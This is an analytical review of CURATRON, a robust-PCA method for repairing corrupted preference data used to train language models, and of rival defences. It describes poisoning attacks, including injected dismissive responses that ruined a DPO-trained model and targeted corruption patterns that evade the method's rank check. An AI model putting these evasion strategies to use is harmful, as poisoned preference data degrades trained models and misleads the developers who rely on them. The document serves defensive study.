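For large n, a change this small cannot reverse the winner of any comparison. To reverse a winner, the attacker has to move a probability across 0.5. When the gap between the two closest responses is small, the better one wins with a probability of about 0.5 + Δ_w/4. The attacker therefore needs a change of at least Δ_w/4, and a larger one for any pair further apart. The permitted change is that large only if log(n)/(Cn) is at least 1/4. Since log(n)/n shrinks towards zero, this is impossible once n is large enough, whatever the value of C. If C were 1, it would already be impossible with nine responses. For the 15 responses above, the attacker could change a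 probability by 0.013 but would need 0.018 to reverse even the closest pair.

So for large n, Theorem 2 covers an attacker who changes the margins of victory but no winners, which excludes the kind of swapped pair used in the poisoning experiments. The theorem also requires at least cn⁴/Δ_w votes per pair, where c is another unspecified constant. For the same 15 responses, n⁴/Δ_w is about 709,000.

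The size limit probably exists because OptSpace fills the gaps before robust PCA removes any gross errors. The known error bound for OptSpace is proportional to the combined strength of all deviations from the true low-rank matrix in the observed entries, including the corruption. A few large false entries can therefore turn into smaller errors spread across the whole completed matrix. Robust PCA can remove large errors in a few cells, but its theorem tolerates errors in every cell only when they are tiny. The proof covers both stages by requiring the corruption to be tiny from the start.

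The proof also does not establish the theorem quite as stated. The theorem limits the largest single corruption, but the proof requires a limit on the corruption's combined strength across the matrix, which many individually small corruptions can exceed.

Nguyen and colleagues plan to tighten the result and suggest building on a 2016 robust PCA method by Yi and colleagues, which also handles matrices with missing entries. Such a method sets suspect entries aside while it fits the low-rank matrix to the remaining known ones. False entries are then less likely to affect the values that fill the gaps, and a guarantee can assume a limit on the number of corruptions instead of their size.

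A developer can also apply Theorem 1 to incomplete data by treating each missing comparison as a corrupted one. The theorem then allows large corruptions alongside missing comparisons, as long as the two together stay within d. With 2,047 evenly spaced responses, each response could have one comparison that is either missing or false.

### Which corrupted comparisons the method can identify

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that RORATRON can identify the corrupted comparisons. The underlying result guarantees only that, under the theorem's conditions, every comparison that robust PCA flags is corrupted. Some corrupted comparisons may go unflagged.

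Any corruptions the method misses must be small. With evenly spaced scores and many responses, the bound of Netrapalli and colleagues limits an unflagged corruption to roughly 100 times the largest sampling error, plus a term for numerical precision. With as many votes as Theorem 1 requires, this limit is well below the smallest score gap, so a missed corruption could not have reversed a winner.

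Outside those conditions, a flag is weaker evidence of corruption. In the five-response example, the first threshold removed two correct results along with the flipped one. The guarantee also applies to only one algorithm, with its threshold setting β at 4μ²r/n. Nguyen and colleagues allow other robust PCA methods, but a developer who uses one needs a separate proof that its flags are reliable.

Some attacks can't be detected from the comparisons alone. If an attacker reverses every result for a prompt, each log-odds value changes sign, but the matrix still has rank 2 and fits BTL perfectly, with the scores in the opposite order. The attacker assumption excludes this case because every comparison is corrupted, but a developer cannot check from the data whether the assumption holds. Augmentation doesn't expose the reversal either, because the made-up entries record only that every real response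 beats every made-up one, which is equally consistent with the reversed scores. The developer would need a few trusted judgements between real responses to detect the reversal.

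## Does it work in tests, and would it work on real preference data?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in simulations, on the comparisons for a single prompt, and in one round of language-model training. Each time, they damaged a clean preference matrix and checked how well the method repaired it. As of December 2026, no one else appears to have published a test of CURATRON.

### Simulated comparisons

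The largest simulation used 500 responses with scores drawn from a bell curve. Nguyen and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen comparisons by shifting their log-odds by 5 to 10, up or down with equal probability. They then ranked the responses using RORATRON and three standard methods that assume the data is correct. Maximum likelihood finds the scores that make the results most probable. Borda count adds up each response's chances of beating the others. Rank Centrality uses a random walk that tends to move from a response to one that beats it, and ranks the responses by how often the walk visits them. RORATRON had the lowest average error over five runs at every setting.

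At one setting, the damage affected about 100 of each response's 499 comparisons. Theorem 1's guarantee allows no corruption in a set of 500 responses, so the algorithm can tolerate far more than the theorem covers. But robust PCA is well suited to removing this kind of damage. When the scores have a standard deviation of 2, as in part of the simulation, two responses typically differ by about 2.8, so a shift of 5 to 10 stands out. The shifts are also random, so they don't combine to produce a false ranking.

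### Fifteen responses to one prompt

A smaller test used real responses. MT-Bench is a set of 80 test prompts with responses from many models, and its first prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Nguyen and colleagues took six of the MT-Bench responses to this prompt, collected nine more from other models and had GPT-4 Turbo score all 15 in one pass, which gave scores from 0.20 to 0.95. They used the BTL formula to compute the preference matrix from these scores, not from votes on pairs of responses. They then deleted 10% of the 105 comparisons and corrupted 10%, and CURATRON recovered the original matrix.

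To test how much damage the method can tolerate, CURATRON runs it five times at each level of damage, on 15-response matrices generated from different random seeds. All five runs used the same seed to place the damage, so they may all have damaged the same pairs. The error in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences between the repaired and true probabilities, divided by the square root of the summed squared true probabilities and given as a percentage.

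| Augmentation | Corrupted | Missing | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| No | 0% | about 40% | 0% |
| No | 10% | 10% | about 1% |
| Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Yes | 20% | 20% | about 2% |

The workshop version modeled corruption differently, using random values between −5 and 5. In it, Nguyen and colleagues report errors of about 6% with 35% of the data corrupted, and about 4% with 15% corrupted and 15% missing.

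These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are, because every probability in such a matrix is fairly close to 0.5. For the Hawaii scores, a matrix with 0.5 in every cell would have an error of only about 15%. A 2% error, spread evenly, is about 0.04 in log-odds. Neighbouring responses usually differ by 0.05, so some of them could swap places.

Augmentation seems to raise the corruption the method can tolerate from 10% to 40%, but much of the increase may come from the larger matrix. Forty per cent of the 105 real pairs is 42 pairs, which is 9.7% of the 435 pairs in the enlarged matrix. The method handled about the same share without augmentation. The gain is still useful if honest votes follow the BTL model.

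The corruption was also mild. It apparently replaced each corrupted probability with a random value between 0.269 and 0.731. (The paper's wording could also mean adding that value to the old probability, but the sum would often exceed 1.) About half of these values leave the winner unchanged, so 40% corruption reverses the winner in only about 20% of comparisons.

An attacker who chooses which pairs to corrupt could do more damage with fewer changes. Each response has 14 comparisons. Suppose the attacker changes eight of them, less than 8% of all pairs, to fit the same false score. A method that looks for the fewest errors would accept the false score and "correct" the six honest results, because that assumes six errors instead of eight, and augmentation can't prevent this.

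### What real votes would change

The 15-response matrices come from scores instead of votes, so they contain no sampling error, which is why an error of exactly 0% is possible. With ten votes per pair, a log-odds value near zero would have a typical sampling error of about 0.63, while the largest true value among the Hawaii responses is 0.75. Replacing a probability at random, as in the test, typically changes the log-odds by about 0.64, so robust PCA would have to separate corruption from sampling error of about the same size.

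The ranking would probably still be roughly right, since each response has 14 comparisons and their errors partly cancel. Identifying the false entries would be much harder, unless the attacker made larger changes. Reducing the typical error to 0.05, the usual gap between neighbours, would take about 1,600 votes per pair. These are simple estimates from the published scores, and no one appears to have run the test with real votes.

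Sampling error also weakens the rank check. It gives almost any 15-response matrix a rank of 14, even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer would need a threshold for how closely a matrix must fit rank 2. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a rank "near 2" but do not specify this threshold.

### From repaired data to a trained model

Only one experiment goes as far as training a model after the repair. Nguyen and colleagues took the responses of 34 models to all 80 MT-Bench prompts, removed duplicates and converted GPT-4's existing ratings into a preference matrix for each prompt. They then attacked the data by adding five short, dismissive responses to each prompt, such as a refusal to spend time on the question. Each added response got a provisional score, typically the average of the existing ones. The attack then set its probability of beating each of 45% of the existing responses to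 between 0.70 and 0.731. It also lowered some of the best responses' probabilities of winning to between 0.50 and 0.55, mostly against weak opponents.

All 80 matrices failed the rank check. Nguyen and colleagues repaired them using RORATRON with augmentation, which gave them original, corrupted and repaired datasets to compare. In each dataset, they paired each of the top three responses to a prompt with a different seven of the 21 lowest-ranked, making 21 pairs per prompt. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Zephyr, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on each dataset. Each copy trained on about 1,680 pairs, in only about 26 updates.

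CURATRON evaluates the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from another GPT-4 Turbo model, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The adjusted win rate was 8.20% for the model trained on the original data, 0.00% for the one trained on corrupted data, and 10.84% for the one trained on repaired data. The model trained on corrupted data gave answers about a tenth as long, which mostly dismissed the user ("I don't have the patience for this right now"). The model trained on repaired data gave answers of normal length.

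This is strong evidence that the attack can ruin a model and that the repair can undo this particular attack. But the conditions favoured the repair. The original matrices had rank 2 by construction, so any departure from rank 2 came from the attacker. The attacker also falsified fewer than half of each dismissive response's comparisons with the existing responses. The rank check would have missed a consistent boost against every other response.

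Nguyen and colleagues report one training run per dataset, so the standard errors, about half a percentage point, reflect variation between questions and not between training runs. They also didn't test any other defence. Even a simple one, such as scoring the top-ranked responses with a reward model, might have caught the dismissive answers. Because every pair had a result, the experiment tested only RORATRON. No one has tested how repairing missing data affects a trained model.

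The repaired data gave a better model than the original data, which is odd because a perfect repair would only restore the original ranking. The difference may be due to chance, given the single runs and the random pairing. Another possibility is that the injected dismissive responses stayed in the repaired data. Their provisional scores would put them near the middle of up to 39 responses, so some could fall among the lowest 21, which supplied the rejected examples. The model would then have been trained directly against dismissive responses, which the original data lacked. This second explanation is conjecture, because Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they removed the injected responses before training.

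### When honest judgements break the pattern

The true matrix always fitted the BTL model in these tests, so they can't show how often the repair would change honest results. Real judges' preferences may not fit a single set of scores, even when each judge is consistent.

Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. With augmentation, the repair would treat at least one of these honest majorities as an error.

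A minority can break the pattern without creating a cycle. Suppose 80% of judges give four responses scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the other 20% give them 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the pooled votes, each response beats the next by 0.57 in log-odds. If the pattern held, the best would beat the worst by three times that, or 1.71, but the actual margin is 1.22. The matrix has rank 4 even though everyone voted honestly.

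*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences with genuine disagreement. It rated most annotators as highly reliable but gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable minority. The estimate assumes that every pair has one correct answer, so it can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual tastes.

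*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) examined 50 human-labelled pairs that a committee of reward models had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some of the labels were correct. Neither paper measures how often the comparisons form cycles or exceed rank 2, so it is unknown how large a problem this is for CURATRON.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the repair could filter out minority groups, but say the method records every entry it changes, so a developer can review those entries and account for the group's preferences, for example by describing the group in the prompt during training. However, CURATRON works with vote shares, so the record of a changed entry includes the pair of responses but not who voted on it. The developer would need separate records to trace the voters.

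For groups that disagree, Nguyen and colleagues suggest fitting a mixture of BTL models, with one set of scores per group, and repairing each group's comparisons separately. This would suit the 80/20 example, but it divides the votes between groups, and most datasets already have too few votes per pair. Nguyen and colleagues leave cyclic preferences to future work on richer models.

### How other defences compare

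Unlike CURATRON, the main competing methods can use ordinary datasets with two responses and one vote per prompt, because they get their evidence from sources such as other reward models or the model being trained.

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench, which does not include CURATRON. They cleaned four popular datasets with each method, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the results with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The method with the highest average reward on all four datasets removes a pair when more than half of six public reward models disagree with its label. It raised the average reward from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's HH data, but only from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback.

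When the same committee reversed the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs, the average reward fell below that of uncleaned data on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li explain that reversing a label doesn't help when the prompt is poor or both responses are harmful, and it does damage when the label was right. CURATRON also corrects results instead of dropping them, though its corrections may be more reliable because they use other comparisons for the same prompt. A developer could also use its flags to remove pairs, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

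Other defences change the training rather than the data. Standard DPO is vulnerable because it weights each pair's update by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the label being correct. The labels with the lowest probability therefore have the most influence. Early robust versions of DPO assume that a fixed share ε of labels is wrong. cDPO, from 2023, subtracts ε from every weight, while rDPO, from 2024, adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to correct the average effect of the errors. ROPO, also from 2024, combines a noise-tolerant loss with discarding or down-weighting uncertain pairs.

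*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced FA-DPO, which estimates a separate ε for each pair from features such as response length. It multiplies the DPO weight by (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε). With ε at 0.2, the weights are as follows.

| Method | Weight when the label looks right (p = 0.9) | Weight when it looks wrong (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.70 |
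| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.21 |

FA-DPO is the only one of the four that greatly reduces the influence of an implausible label. Xu and colleagues tested it by reversing up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. When 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback were reversed, a small model trained with FA-DPO picked the better response in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for ROPO, the best of the other methods tested. But the simulated errors depended on features of the responses, and FA-DPO could predict them well from length, the only feature it could use in these tests, whereas length might not predict which labels an attacker would reverse.

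RE-PO combines p with an estimate of how reliable the annotator is. If the model gives a label a 10% chance of being right but the annotator is right 90% of the time, the two cancel out and the label gets a confidence of 50%. Training then favours the recorded label or its reverse according to that confidence. The method works better when annotators are identified, but it can treat a whole dataset as the work of one annotator.

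On AlpacaEval 2, Cao and colleagues used RE-PO to raise the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, while rDPO reached 28.1%. On MultiPref, where they could estimate each annotator's reliability, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The 35.5% result fell to about 31% when the assumed reliability started at 99% or 75% instead of 90%. RE-PO also needs a starting model whose preferences are already reasonable, since a badly misaligned one could give false labels high confidence.

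CURATRON does not depend on a model's judgement in this way, which would be an advantage if the available models shared a bias. But its win rates can't be compared directly with RE-PO's, because the starting models and training data differ. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested their methods against injected responses or a backdoor triggered by a chosen phrase.
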